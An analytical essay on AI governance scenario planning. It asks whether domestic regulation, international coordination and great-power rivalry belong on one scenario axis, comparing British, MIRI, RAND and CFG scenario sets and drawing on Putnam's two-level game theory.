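# One axis or several? Domestic regulation, international coordination and great-power rivalry in AI scenarios

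## Scenario axes and the three parts of AI governance

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can forecast. Planners write several contrasting stories about how the world might develop, then ask how a policy or an investment would fare in each. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, trace the practice to the French government, the RAND Corporation and the US military in the 1950s, and to Royal Dutch Shell, which brought it into business in the 1970s. Governments and research institutes now write such stories about artificial intelligence (AI). These stories need some account of governance, meaning the laws, institutions and agreements that people use to steer what AI developers do.

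A scenario writer can treat governance as one quantity that runs from weak to strong, or as three variables: how well states control AI developers at home, how far states coordinate with each other, and how hostile the great powers are to one another. One quantity is enough if the three always rise and fall together. If they can move separately, a planner who uses a single scale will miss some plausible futures.

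### How two axes make four scenarios

A scenario set is a group of contrasting stories about the future, published together for planning. For example, officials can test a draft policy against each of the five futures in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) to see where the policy would fail. The Office does not estimate how likely each future is.

The usual building block is a scenario axis, an uncertain variable with two described extremes. The same office's *Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for civil servants, sets out the steps. A workshop begins with at least ten "critical uncertainties", forces that are highly important and highly uncertain. Participants restate each one as a continuum between two opposite outcomes. They sort these axes into two categories that should be independent of each other, such as technological and social, and pick the most important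 axis from each. Crossing the two axes gives four cells, one for each combination of extremes, and the group writes a named story for each, covering work, politics, the economy and so on.

Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, credit this two-by-two matrix to Pierre Wack at Shell and its popularity to Peter Schwartz's book *The Art of the Long View* (1991). They catalogued more than two dozen scenario techniques and regretted that most practitioners knew only this one. They thought it had the right mix of sophistication and ease for a professional audience, but that two dimensions can almost never capture the uncertainties of the future. Wendy Schultz, Christian Crews and Richard Lum (2012), in the Journal of Futures Studies, report critics' complaints that the method produces a "flatland" of futures in which nobody examines today's worldviews,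 and that it tries to draw four unique futures from only two drivers. The method is also less simple than it looks. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, found that planners of the same school interpret the matrix in significantly different ways.

Planners keep to few axes mainly because each additional two-ended axis doubles the number of combinations. The Government Office for Science used five axes in its earlier set of scenarios, from 2023, which gave 32 combinations. Its team removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts then voted for a final five. For *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the Brussels think tank CFG started from nine yes-or-no parameters, which gave 512 combinations. Its team cut and grouped these into about ten scenarios. Both teams used morphological analysis, which involves listing and examining every combination of several variables.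 CFG's project ran for eight months, whereas an ordinary workshop lasts an afternoon. *Scenarios* (2024), the worksheet that accompanies the Toolkit, allows each group 15 minutes per future, so four futures take an hour and eight would take two.

### Domestic control, coordination and rivalry

Domestic control is a state's legal power and practical ability to make AI developers on its territory follow rules. A law that the state cannot enforce gives it little control. One sign of domestic control would be a regulator ordering a frontier developer (a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time) to hold back a model, and the developer obeying.

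International coordination is agreement between states on AI rules, standards, limits or information sharing. CFG's indicator of it is demanding, requiring at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, to adopt a binding framework that restricts the development of AI models above some threshold. A testing standard shared by only a few allies would also be a narrower form of coordination.

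Great-power rivalry is the degree of hostility and strategic competition between the leading states, chiefly the United States and China. CFG's sign of this rivalry is both governments launching big national projects to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI before the other does. Investing more than $10 billion or nationalising domestic companies would count as such a project.

Low rivalry and coordination are easy to confuse. Friendly states can have no agreement about AI because neither saw the need for one, and hostile states can sign one because each fears what the other might build. CFG therefore treats rivalry and agreement as separate parameters, whereas the Government Office for Science puts both on one axis, "Global cooperation".

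A merged axis is a single scenario axis that stands for several variables at once. It is easy to write one without noticing. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), in its guidance on the two-by-two matrix, gives the example of an axis for the pace of AI adoption that runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption". This axis combines speed and fairness, so it cannot represent adoption that is rapid but uneven. An axis from weak to strong governance works the same way. At the strong end, states control their developers, coordinate with each other and live in relative calm, while at the weak end none of these conditions holds. The axis leaves out mixed futures, in which only one or two of these conditions hold.

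### Why a planner might merge the variables

There are plausible reasons to expect the three to move together. A government that fears losing an AI race has a motive to spare its own developers costly rules and to withhold information from its rival. An international agreement achieves little unless each state can make its own developers comply. A serious AI accident might frighten governments into both regulating more at home and cooperating more abroad. If such links are strong, lax rules, failed talks and hostility will tend to occur together, and a single axis can fairly represent all three.

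Correlated axes also make a poor grid. If domestic control and coordination nearly always rise together, crossing them produces two cells out of four that describe worlds that hardly ever occur, and readers who find half the stories implausible may stop trusting the rest. Adding rivalry as a third axis produces stories that differ from their neighbours only in some detail. The independence rule in the *Futures Toolkit* is meant to prevent these problems, and the toolkit also lets planners build an "overarching" axis from a cluster of uncertainties. CFG likewise filtered its parameters for "causal independence", so that each would add variation of its own. By that standard, planners should merge variables that are really one.

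Readers' attention also limits the number of scenarios. According to Chermack and colleagues, planners typically develop a small set of contrasting scenarios, and CFG expected that about ten would be enough to show the range without overwhelming readers. Governance is also seldom the only subject. With two values per axis, one axis for AI capability and one for governance make four scenarios, while splitting governance into three axes makes sixteen. Few ministers will read sixteen scenarios, and a team that uses its axes on governance has none left for jobs or security.

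### Why a planner might split them

The three parts of AI governance have different causes. Domestic control depends on legislatures, courts, agency budgets and the lobbying strength of developers. Coordination depends on whether governments can reach an agreement and check that the others keep it. Rivalry has causes well outside AI. For example, CFG lists Chinese action against Taiwan, over which AI regulators have no say, among the events that would make a US-China AI arms race more likely.

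The three parts also differ in the policy tools they involve and in who controls them. The Government Office for Science leaves British policy out of its scenarios so that officials can test policy against them. Those officials can choose how to control developers in Britain, but they have to cope with American and Chinese rules and with relations between Washington and Beijing. If a single axis combines all of these, a reader can't tell which part of a good or bad future resulted from a government's own decisions.

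CFG tracks rivalry because an arms race could end in war and tempt developers to cut corners on safety. It tracks international agreement because of the "unilateralist curse", the tendency of individual actors to press ahead regardless of the risk to others. Better relations between the United States and China would reduce the risk of war but would not stop a reckless company in either country.

The sample pandemic axis in the *Scenarios* worksheet shows how merging several variables into one axis can leave out real outcomes. One end is a short pandemic with decisive responses, fast vaccine development and no recurrence, and the other is a long one with the opposite of each. COVID-19 brought vaccines within a year but recurred anyway, and a planner using that axis in 2019 would have had no scenario with that combination.

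A single axis from weak to strong also encourages planners to write a best case, a worst case and something in between. According to Bishop and colleagues, planners used to do this but stopped because clients almost always chose the middle one.

When the Government Office for Science revised its axes for 2026, it separated job losses from AI adoption, to avoid conflating how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs. It also moved constraints on AI development, such as limits on computing power, onto the capability axis, because the correlation there was more direct. It decided whether to separate or combine variables case by case, which seems right.

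### Eight futures and the share that a merged axis hides

If each variable takes one of two values, there are eight possible futures.

| Domestic control | Coordination | Rivalry | What such a world might look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | High | Low | The "strong governance" end of the merged axis |
| Strong | High | High | Hostile powers regulate firmly and keep a narrow treaty |
| Strong | Low | Low | Friendly states regulate separately, with clashing rules |
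| Strong | Low | High | Each power directs its own developers in a race |
| Weak | High | Low | Governments sign accords that their developers can ignore |
| Weak | High | High | Rivals agree on one shared danger and leave companies alone |
| Weak | Low | Low | Relations are calm and nobody governs AI |
| Weak | Low | High | The "weak governance" end of the merged axis |

The merged axis keeps the top and bottom rows and omits the six between them. How much this matters depends on how often those six would occur, and a simple model gives a rough idea.

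Score each variable so that high is favourable, which means reversing rivalry. Let the three scores follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in three dimensions) and split each at its median. Let every pair have the same correlation r, which is 0 for unrelated variables and 1 for variables in lockstep. Two such variables land on opposite sides of their medians with probability arccos(r)/π. In a mixed future one variable stands against the other two, so exactly two of the three pairs disagree; in the remaining futures no pair does. The expected number of disagreeing pairs, 3·arccos(r)/π, is therefore twice the share of mixed futures. Rearranged, the share of futures in which all three variables agree is

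1/4 + 3·arcsin(r)/(2π)

| Correlation r | All three agree | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 78% | 22% |

Even a correlation of 0.8, which would count as very strong in most of social science, leaves nearly a third of futures off the merged axis.

The three correlations need not be equal. Suppose domestic control and coordination correlate at 0.8, and reversed rivalry correlates with each of them at only 0.2. About 54% of futures are then mixed, but control and coordination differ in only about 20%. A planner could combine control and coordination into one axis, give rivalry its own, and keep the usual two-by-two grid of four scenarios.

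This model is only an illustration, since nobody has measured r for AI futures. It also favors splitting the axis, because it counts a future as mixed even when all three variables are near their averages and one falls just on the opposite side from the other two, whereas scenario axes describe extremes. If we count only futures in which every variable is more than one standard deviation from its average, the mixed share at r = 0.5 drops from half to about 4%. But only about 7% of all futures meet that condition, so the two ends of the merged axis are rare too.

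### Three tests for the evidence

One question for any evidence, then, is how strongly each pair is correlated. Nobody can observe these correlations directly, because only one future will happen. They have to be estimated from proxies such as past arms agreements, differences between countries, or expert judgement, and each of these can mislead in a different way.

Two variables may be highly correlated because one drives the other, because something else drives both, or because one administration happened to favour both. A scenario set in 2030 or 2040 should rely only on causal links that would hold under new leaders and new technology. The reason for the correlation also matters to anyone who wants to intervene. A diplomat who secures an international agreement will also strengthen domestic control if such agreements cause stronger control, but not if a common cause produces both.

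The remaining test is whether the mixed futures call for different decisions. A government might have to divide a budget between inspectors at home and negotiators abroad. If it would split the money the same way in all eight futures, merging the variables does no harm, even if they are only loosely related. A mixed future's likelihood does not settle whether to include it. CFG left out the combination of powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download) without large-scale misuse, explaining that misuse mattered more to policy, not that the combination was unlikely. By the same reasoning, a mixed future with a one-in-thirty chance deserves its own scenario if it would overturn the plan.

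## How published AI scenario sets divide governance

AI scenario sets usually have axes such as how capable AI becomes or how many companies build it, and seldom have one labelled "governance". The three parts of governance are placed wherever they fit, so great-power rivalry and international coordination may share an axis, and domestic regulation often has none. The Government Office for Science set of June 2026 is the easiest to examine because it includes a score for every scenario on every axis.

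### One British scale for agreement and hostility

The Office built its five futures from six critical uncertainties. Capability is how far AI advances. Distribution and model access covers how many companies and countries build the leading systems, and who can use them. Security covers whether AI stays under human control and how much malicious actors exploit it. The other three are adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each uncertainty has a scale from 1 to 5, whose ends mark the limits of what the Office considers plausible by 2030.

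At 1 on the cooperation scale, rivalry to build the most powerful and militarised AI drives fragmentation and conflict, and disrupts AI supply chains. At 5, nations agree on shared standards for governing AI and supply chains are fairly stable, but strategic competition and the militarisation of AI continue. Moving along the scale therefore changes together how much states agree, how dangerous their rivalry is and how well trade works.

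The top end of the scale was friendlier in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), where high cooperation meant that international partners shared resources and aligned their regulations while conflict fell. The new wording is more believable for a horizon only four years off, and it allows for agreement between rivals, which the old axis excluded. But it doesn't allow for low rivalry, so it excludes four of the eight combinations of control, coordination and rivalry. The document mentions worldwide harmony over safety standards only as an example of a shock that the Office does not expect.

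The stories behind the scores differ more than the numbers suggest. (The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US.)

| Future | Cooperation score | Agreement between states | Hostility between states | State control over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | No new agreement | Competition, trade controls and cyberattacks, but no serious escalation | Not part of the story |
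| Open Frontier | 2 | Two spheres, one led by the US and one by China | High, with conflict in East Asia | Western rules have little hold on Chinese systems |
| Augmented Growth | 5 | Allies share safety standards; wider compliance is partial | Rivalry continues, with suspicion of cheating | US government steers the leading companies |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | No new agreement | Little open conflict; access to AI depends on political alignment | US government steers the leading companies |
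| Take-Off | 1 | Competing alliance blocs | An arms race as tense as the Cold War | US partnership of state and companies; China nationalises its AI sector |

The top score, 5, goes to Augmented Growth. In this scenario, allies including the EU and the Five Eyes share safety standards for the most capable systems, after dangerous incidents frightened governments into acting. Compliance with wider international baselines is only partial, and suspicion is growing that some nations are cheating. A scenario can evidently get the top score without China adopting the allies' standards.

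Slow Burn gets a 3 without any new agreement. Its governments restrict trade in critical AI inputs and often attack each other's networks. The middling score seems to be due to defences good enough to prevent serious escalation.

Transformation Economy and Take-Off both score 1, but for very different reasons. Take-Off is an arms race in which states behave recklessly because even a small lead could leave an adversary defenceless. In Transformation Economy, countries such as Britain depend on foreign AI for productivity and defence, and have little leverage in negotiations with the countries that supply it. A British diplomat would want a way to prevent war in Take-Off and bargaining power with Washington in Transformation Economy, which is a good reason to score the two scenarios on different scales.

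Rivalry seems to affect these scores more than agreement does. Take-Off's predecessor in the first set scored 2, and the Office says it lowered Take-Off's score to 1 because the AI race is now a key theme. Allies still cooperate in Take-Off, where the United States gives its Five Eyes partners limited access to its best systems months before the public gets them, but this does not raise the score.

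The Office split labour displacement from adoption in response to peer reviewers' comments, and the same reasoning would separate how far states agree from how hostile they are to each other. The Office's evidence annex covers "international cooperation" and "global conflict" under separate headings, but the axis combines them. The Office also renamed this uncertainty from "Geopolitics" to "Global cooperation", a narrower title for much the same contents.

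Leaving this axis alone is defensible. The set has to serve every department, and more of them deal with jobs than with arms races. The annex also gives reasons to expect conflict and cooperation to move in opposite directions, because without cooperation states duplicate or oppose each other's safety standards, and may race. But it also allows for the reverse, since higher capability could start an arms race or "mobilise cooperation", and poor security could push states to cooperate.

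### Domestic control without a scale

The Office leaves out British policy, and its economic assumptions narrow the range of futures further. One assumption, which the Office notes holds in all five futures, is that neither regulation nor a public backlash has stopped events from unfolding as described. The set therefore excludes any future in which a state stops its developers.

The scenarios had to cover American policy somewhere, since US companies build the leading systems in most of them, and they do so under "Distribution and model access". Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy contain almost the same sentence there: the US government uses a range of policy levers to control the direction, impact and applications of the leading AI companies, but has not taken full ownership. Augmented Growth scores 5 for cooperation, while Transformation Economy scores 1.

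This is thin evidence for separating domestic control from coordination. Taken at face value, it means that firm American control of developers is compatible with both the best and the worst international relations on the scale. But the two futures have the same capability score, and their paragraphs on capability also match nearly word for word, so the Office probably wrote the sentence once, as background for that level of technology, and used it twice.

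The distribution score reflects the number of competitors, the price of AI and the strength of open models, so it does not measure state control either. The score is 3 in Augmented Growth, 1 in Transformation Economy and 2 in Take-Off. Take-Off has by far the strongest state control of the three. Its leading US companies have merged into a partnership with the government that decides who may use the best systems. Yet its score falls between those of the other two scenarios, where the US government only uses policy levers.

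Another part of domestic regulation appears under cooperation. In Open Frontier, Western regulations have little effect on the leading Chinese systems, which are the default choice in most of the world outside the US and Europe. Western states would not solve this problem even with full control over their own domestic developers.

The missing scale does little harm for British civil servants, because they supply British control themselves when they use the scenarios. The Office also hopes that other governments will use the set, but it suits them less well. An American official who wanted to test a licensing law, for example, would find American policy already fixed in the scenarios.

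The Department of Health and Social Care put governance back in when it adapted the set. It redefined "Security" as whether governance frameworks can manage risk without holding back competitiveness. "Global cooperation" came to mean whether the UK builds or buys its AI, and how much influence it has over international standards. These are sensible questions for a health department, but they have little to do with arms races. An axis that combines several things is easy to reinterpret, so two departments could both report "low cooperation" and mean different things.

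### From 32 combinations to five futures

The Office prepared the first set quickly for the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. It consulted more than 70 experts, listed 27 narrow uncertainties and grouped them into five broad ones. The geopolitical group covered cooperation on AI, cooperation on other matters such as climate change, the level of conflict in the world, and dependence on global supply chains.

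Next, the team described two extremes for each group, an approach it called an "unrealistically binary simplification." It cut the resulting 32 combinations to 13 by checking whether each extreme was compatible with the extremes of the other axes. Experts then voted on the final five, looking for diverse and interesting futures.

The procedure could not test whether rivalry and coordination belong together, because the team grouped them on one axis before making any comparisons. Five axes make ten pairs of axes, each with four possible pairings of extremes, so there were 40 pairs of extremes to compare. High coordination with high conflict was not among them, because both variables were on the same axis. The cut from 32 combinations to 13 is therefore some evidence on whether, for example, international cooperation can coexist with unsafe AI, but not on whether hostile states can cooperate.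 Testing that would have required splitting the axis first, then comparing 60 pairs and sorting through 64 combinations.

For 2026 the Office replaced the binary extremes with the five-point scale and revised its old futures. It also added Augmented Growth, the only future with entirely new themes, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. In the first set it had deliberately avoided largely favourable futures. Augmented Growth is the only 2026 future that scores 5 for cooperation, so the set includes that score because the Office wanted more balance.

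The scores therefore can't be used as data on how the variables move together. Cooperation and security have a correlation of about 0.7 across the five futures, which fits the Office's view that security depends on internationally agreed standards. But the Office picked the five for contrast, and a different five could have produced a correlation of zero or below. The scores do show which combinations a well-advised team was willing to present to ministers.

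### Four strategies from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Barnett and Scher (2025) based the four scenarios in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* on what governments might do, and used them to organise about 400 research questions. Both work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and believe that AI far more capable than people would by default lead to human extinction. One of the main differences between the scenarios is how much control the state has over developers, which the British set has no scale for.

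In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI work anywhere, and eventually use them to impose a moratorium that could last decades. In the US National Project, the US government is heavily involved in AI development, restricts exports and races for a decisive advantage over all other nations. Light-Touch resembles the arrangements of 2025, in which company executives and boards are in charge and the government mostly helps with security. In Threat of Sabotage, the great powers hold AI back by threatening to wreck each other's projects, using anything from cyberattacks to physical attacks that destroy data centres.

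Off Switch and Halt sits at the "strong governance" end of an axis that merges domestic control with international cooperation. The US National Project does not fit on that axis because it combines strong domestic control with an arms race. Light-Touch also fits poorly, because it combines weaker domestic control with what may be milder rivalry. Barnett and Scher think it would alarm China less than a government project would, because the US would give no overt sign that it meant to disempower China. China would then feel less need to race or to sabotage American work. If they are right, tighter control at home can make rivalry worse, which contradicts the merged axis's assumption that control and good relations go together.

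The purpose of the control matters, though. In the National Project, Washington takes charge in order to win, whereas a regulator who held companies back for safety would send Beijing a different signal. None of the four scenarios includes a country that does this alone. Light-Touch might also stay calm only briefly, since Barnett and Scher expect foreign states to steal American models and competition to become intense.

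They rated each scenario for four dangers:

| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in, such as lasting tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The four scenarios do not fit on a single scale from weak to strong governance where more governance always means less danger, because their order changes between columns. Light-Touch is worse than the National Project for misuse but better for war. The danger of misuse is high only where the government leaves companies largely alone, and the danger of war is high in the two scenarios where great powers race or threaten each other. A planner who cares about both dangers therefore needs at least two scales to describe the scenarios.

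These ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who openly favour the Off Switch. The ratings follow mainly from the scenario descriptions. They are good evidence of how Barnett and Scher think the dangers work, but not of how large the dangers are.

Some mixed futures appear only as a scenario develops. Threat of Sabotage starts with limits on AI but no agreement about them. It lasts only if each side can detect a forbidden project and stop it before the other gains a decisive lead. Barnett and Scher suggest that rivals could agree to monitor each other's work, or even dismantle data centres so that a secret project would take longer. The result would look much like an Off Switch, so coordination could go from low to high while the two sides remained rivals.

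In one of Light-Touch's several possible endings, the United States and China agree to inspect each other's AI projects. Domestic control probably could not stay weak for long under such an agreement, because a government that promises inspections must be able to make its companies admit inspectors. The ending may therefore not be the mix of weak domestic control and high coordination that it first appears to be.

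### RAND's eight futures and the balance of power

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2025) describes eight futures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. The futures come from crossing two axes that concern power. The first is whether a single actor leads AGI development or several actors race closely. The second has four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts.

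None of the three parts of governance has its own axis here. Domestic control is one cause of centralisation, since rules about who may develop AI, like export controls on chips, can leave only a few actors in the field. The team treats states' appetite for global governance as a side variable and discusses it where it matters. Rivalry is partly included in both axes, because the decentralised futures start from a tight race and the outcomes are mostly about who gains on whom. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the axes are "not fully independent" and discuss in each scenario how one affects the other.

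Two of the eight scenarios have high rivalry but differ in coordination. In Cold War 2, the United States and China develop roughly equal AGI, and their hostility leaves little room for coordination on safety. In The Corked Bottle they are just as suspicious of each other, but an accident, such as a malfunction that damages critical infrastructure, leads them to sign a treaty that restricts AGI and opens data centres to international monitors. In this team's scenarios, then, hostility makes agreement difficult but does not rule it out.

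Verification of the treaty in The Corked Bottle is patchy, and both powers keep funding AGI in breach of its terms. The treaty still slows them down considerably and keeps the technology away from terrorists and other non-state actors. A planner could rate coordination in this scenario as high because both powers signed a treaty, or as low because both violate it, so a scenario axis should make clear whether it measures agreement or compliance.

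In another future, a coalition of democracies leads. American and European regulators adopt a unified approach to AGI, and the United States and its allies restrict their adversaries' access to chips and data. The allies use their coordination against their rivals, so this scenario would belong at both ends of a scale running from hostile fragmentation to peaceful agreement.

The New '90s is another future that a merged axis would leave out. The US government takes direct control of AI development, working closely with American companies, and other countries fall more than a year behind. Control at home is strong, and the United States leads without needing a treaty with its rivals.

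The outcome axis separates some scenarios but hides important differences between others. The halted column includes both The Corked Bottle, where a treaty holds AGI back, and Mushroom Cloud Computing, where a war does. A foreign minister would prepare for these two futures in opposite ways.

Pavel and colleagues chose futures for the size of their impact rather than their probability. They drafted the scenarios from existing literature, tested them in 26 interviews and revised them. Most interviewees were AI experts, and the team warns that the experts' blind spots may have shaped the result. The eight resulting futures show that a treaty between bitter rivals seemed coherent enough to survive several rounds of criticism, but they don't show that treaties with cheating are common.

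### Separate parameters and a single fork

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) comes closest to cleanly separating rivalry from agreement. It gives each its own parameter, which lets its team consider an arms race with an agreement, or no arms race and no agreement. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the five resulting scenarios.

CFG does not fully separate domestic control from rivalry between states, because it counts nationalisation for strategic advantage as a sign of an arms race. If a government took over its AI developers, an observer would have to work out the motive before knowing which variable had changed.

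Separate parameters can still influence each other. The Centre for Future Generations concludes that geopolitical rivalry and market incentives encourage superficial shortcuts on the technical safeguards that keep AI under human control. A team that thinks rivalry tends to weaken safety measures may still want to examine cases where it does not.

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, is a single detailed story with two endings, called "slowdown" and "race", and has no axes. The labels describe pace but reveal little about governance. A planner would need to know whether a slowdown came from a cautious company, a domestic regulator or a treaty.

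*AI 2027* also differs from the other scenario sets in aiming for predictive accuracy. When published, it treated 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, and a note added later stresses that the date is not known. Because it makes a forecast, readers can eventually check it against events. They cannot check the British set this way, because the real future is expected to combine elements of all five of its worlds.

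### The sets side by side

| Set | Domestic control | Coordination | Rivalry | Mixed futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, first set | British policy fixed; no axis | Merged with rivalry | Merged with coordination | The axis excludes agreement between hostile states |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | British policy fixed; foreign control appears only in the stories | Merged with rivalry | Merged with coordination, and present at both ends | Allied standards amid rivalry; state-directed AI in an arms race |
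| Barnett and Scher | No axis, but varies | No axis, but varies | No axis, but varies | State project in an arms race; mutual threats that lead to monitoring |
| Pavel and colleagues | No axis; a cause of centralisation | No axis; a side variable | Partly inside both axes | Treaty between cheating rivals; allied pact against adversaries |
| CFG | Partly inside the sign of an arms race | Own parameter | Own parameter | The method allows an arms race alongside an agreement |

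None of these teams gave each of the three variables its own axis, but four of the five sets contain or allow futures that a single scale from weak to strong governance would leave out. On balance, this favours separating the variables, because teams with different purposes repeatedly produced mixed futures even when their axes did not require them. It is still only evidence of what the teams found plausible. Coherent stories are easy to write, and mixed futures may appeal to authors partly because they are more interesting to read.

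The sets are also not fully independent of one another. Barnett and Scher took their National Project from essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Their sabotage scenario resembles one by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Pavel and colleagues cite Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and *AI 2027* as earlier scenario work, and CFG used a RAND study on emerging technology as one of its models. Several of these works centre on a contest between the United States and China, so it would be wrong to treat each set that repeats the contest as independent evidence that it is likely.

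That shared starting point may explain the largest gap. None of the British, MIRI or RAND scenarios describes a world in which friendly great powers each regulate AI firmly but under separate and clashing rules. Calm relations between the great powers are rare in these futures. "Off Switch and Halt" and the early phase of "Light-Touch" come closest, and the British set of 2026 has competition at every point on its scale. Yet friendly states already disagree about AI. Britain and the United States were the only participants that declined to sign the joint principles of the 2025 global AI summit, while the EU was trying to lead on regulation. If relations between Washington and Beijing improved, such disagreements might become the main obstacle to common rules, and a planner who relied on these sets would have no scenario for that.

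## What game theory says about links between domestic rules and international agreements

Scenario writers can make almost any mix of domestic rules, treaties and hostility sound plausible. In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a modeller must state what each government wants, knows and can do. The modeller can then work out whether strict domestic rules make an international agreement more or less likely.

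### Bargaining abroad and at home

At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth, and the United States to end government control of its oil prices. They kept almost all of these promises. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam argued that they would probably not have made these changes without the summit, and that the deal was possible only because a powerful minority in each government already wanted what the other countries were demanding.

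Putnam describes international negotiations as a game on two levels. At Level I, negotiators from each country bargain and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator takes it home for ratification. Ratification here covers any decision needed to endorse the deal or carry it out, from a Senate vote to the cooperation of trade unions. People at home can only accept or reject the deal, because an amendment would reopen the talks. A country's win-set is the set of all deals that would be ratified at home. Agreement is possible only where the win-sets overlap.

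Dictatorships have win-sets too, since generals or party factions may be able to block a deal. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty.

The size of a win-set depends partly on what people at home expect to happen if the talks fail. They compare the deal with no deal, not with an ideal one, so those who would lose little from failure are less likely to accept it. For this reason, Putnam expected large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains.

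Disagreement at home can enlarge a country's win-set, the set of international deals that could win domestic approval. Suppose 45% of voters would accept only deal X, another 45% would accept only deal Y, and the remaining 10% would accept either. Each deal would get 55% of the vote against no deal. If 90% of voters would accept only X, then only X could pass. A country divided over AI rules may therefore be easier to negotiate with than one united behind a single policy.

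Domestic institutions also affect which deals can be ratified. A two-thirds vote in the US Senate is harder to win than a simple majority, and strong party discipline widens the range of deals a leader can get through. Negotiators can also enlarge their win-sets with favours, as when Jimmy Carter's White House offered public works projects to wavering senators to save the Panama Canal treaty.

A leader can veto a deal even when the two sides' win-sets overlap. In 1919 perhaps 80% of the US public and Senate would have accepted the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations. Those reservations were also acceptable to Britain and France, but President Woodrow Wilson refused them.

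### Broken promises and tied hands

Putnam calls it voluntary defection when a government could keep its promise but breaks it for its own advantage. Defection is involuntary when the government means to keep its promise but cannot get the domestic approval it needs. For example, US negotiators once agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused.

An AI treaty could fail because a state secretly trains a forbidden model, or because a state signs in good faith and then finds that its courts or developers block the limits. Inspections and penalties deter deliberate cheating, but they don't help a government that lacks the power to comply and needs more domestic control. The two cases can be hard to tell apart, because a state that cheats can claim that its parliament stopped it from complying.

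Greater freedom at home, or a larger win-set, makes an agreement more likely but tends to worsen the negotiator's terms. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator who visibly cannot concede forces the other side to do so. During the Panama Canal talks, American officials repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. A dictator cannot easily use this tactic, since nobody believes that his parliament would stop him.

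### A worked example with AI rules

Suppose states A and B are negotiating one common level of strictness for AI rules, where 0 means no rules and 100 means a ban on frontier development. A would ratify anything from 20 to 50, and B anything from 40 to 80, so they can agree on anything from 40 to 50. The room for a deal is the lower of the two maximums minus the higher of the two minimums.

| Change at home | A would ratify | B would ratify | Possible deals |
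|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20–50 | 40–80 | 40–50 |
| A's AI industry gains some influence | 20–45 | 40–80 | 40–45 |
| A's AI industry gains a veto | 20–35 | 40–80 | None |
| A law in A raises its floor | 45–50 | 40–80 | 45–50 |
| The law raises A's ceiling as well | 45–65 | 40–80 | 45–65 |
| A law in B raises its floor | 20–50 | 55–80 | None |

A little industry pressure helps A's negotiator if she wants light rules, because she can truthfully say she can't go above 45. An industry veto that cuts A's ceiling to 35 puts it five points below B's floor, and the talks fail.

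A domestic law that only raises A's floor never creates room for a deal. A floor of up to 40 changes nothing, and a higher one removes the most lenient options. But the law may also raise A's ceiling. Companies that already obey strict rules at home have less to lose from a treaty, and they gain if it binds their foreign competitors. The law has made "no deal" worse for them, which by Putnam's logic enlarges the win-set. If the ceiling rises to 65, the room for a deal doubles from 10 points to 20.

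The law could also have the opposite effect. Voters who feel that it protects them may see less need for concessions abroad. If the stricter state, B, raises its floor to 55, no deal is possible. Stronger rules can therefore help an agreement if the lenient state adopts them and prevent one if the strict state does.

Domestic control also includes the ability to enforce rules, which makes a government's promises more credible whether it has strict laws or few rules. Among states with excellent inspectors, one with a strict law may refuse a weak treaty, while one with few rules can accept a wide range of treaties and carry them out.

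The ranges in the example can also move during the talks. A government can trade one issue for another, so B might overcome A's industry veto by offering those companies access to B's market. Foreign pressure can also change opinion at home. Putnam thought such pressure was more likely to persuade if it came from a country with close ties, and more likely to cause a backlash if it came from an adversary. Great-power rivalry could therefore determine whether diplomacy strengthens or weakens domestic AI rules.

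### Competition between regulators and companies

AI developers can lobby against a treaty, evade a country's rules or stop selling there, so Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model regulation as a game between governments and companies.

In the national version, a government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies choose to comply or evade. The government can respond to evasion with tougher enforcement, such as applying its law to conduct abroad, or tolerate it. Companies can then leave the market. Companies are more likely to comply when evasion would leave them worse off or when they fear stricter rules later. If the government lacks technical skill or political will, some companies comply while others do not.

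The international version adds competition between governments for AI investment and strategic advantage, and it has four possible outcomes. The paper does not score these outcomes for control or coordination, so the last two columns here are an interpretation.

| Outcome | When it tends to occur | Domestic control | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several local regimes | Compliance is cheap and states tolerate some evasion | Partial | Low |
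| Harmonised rules | Differences between national rules become too costly | Weak or strong, depending on the rules | High |
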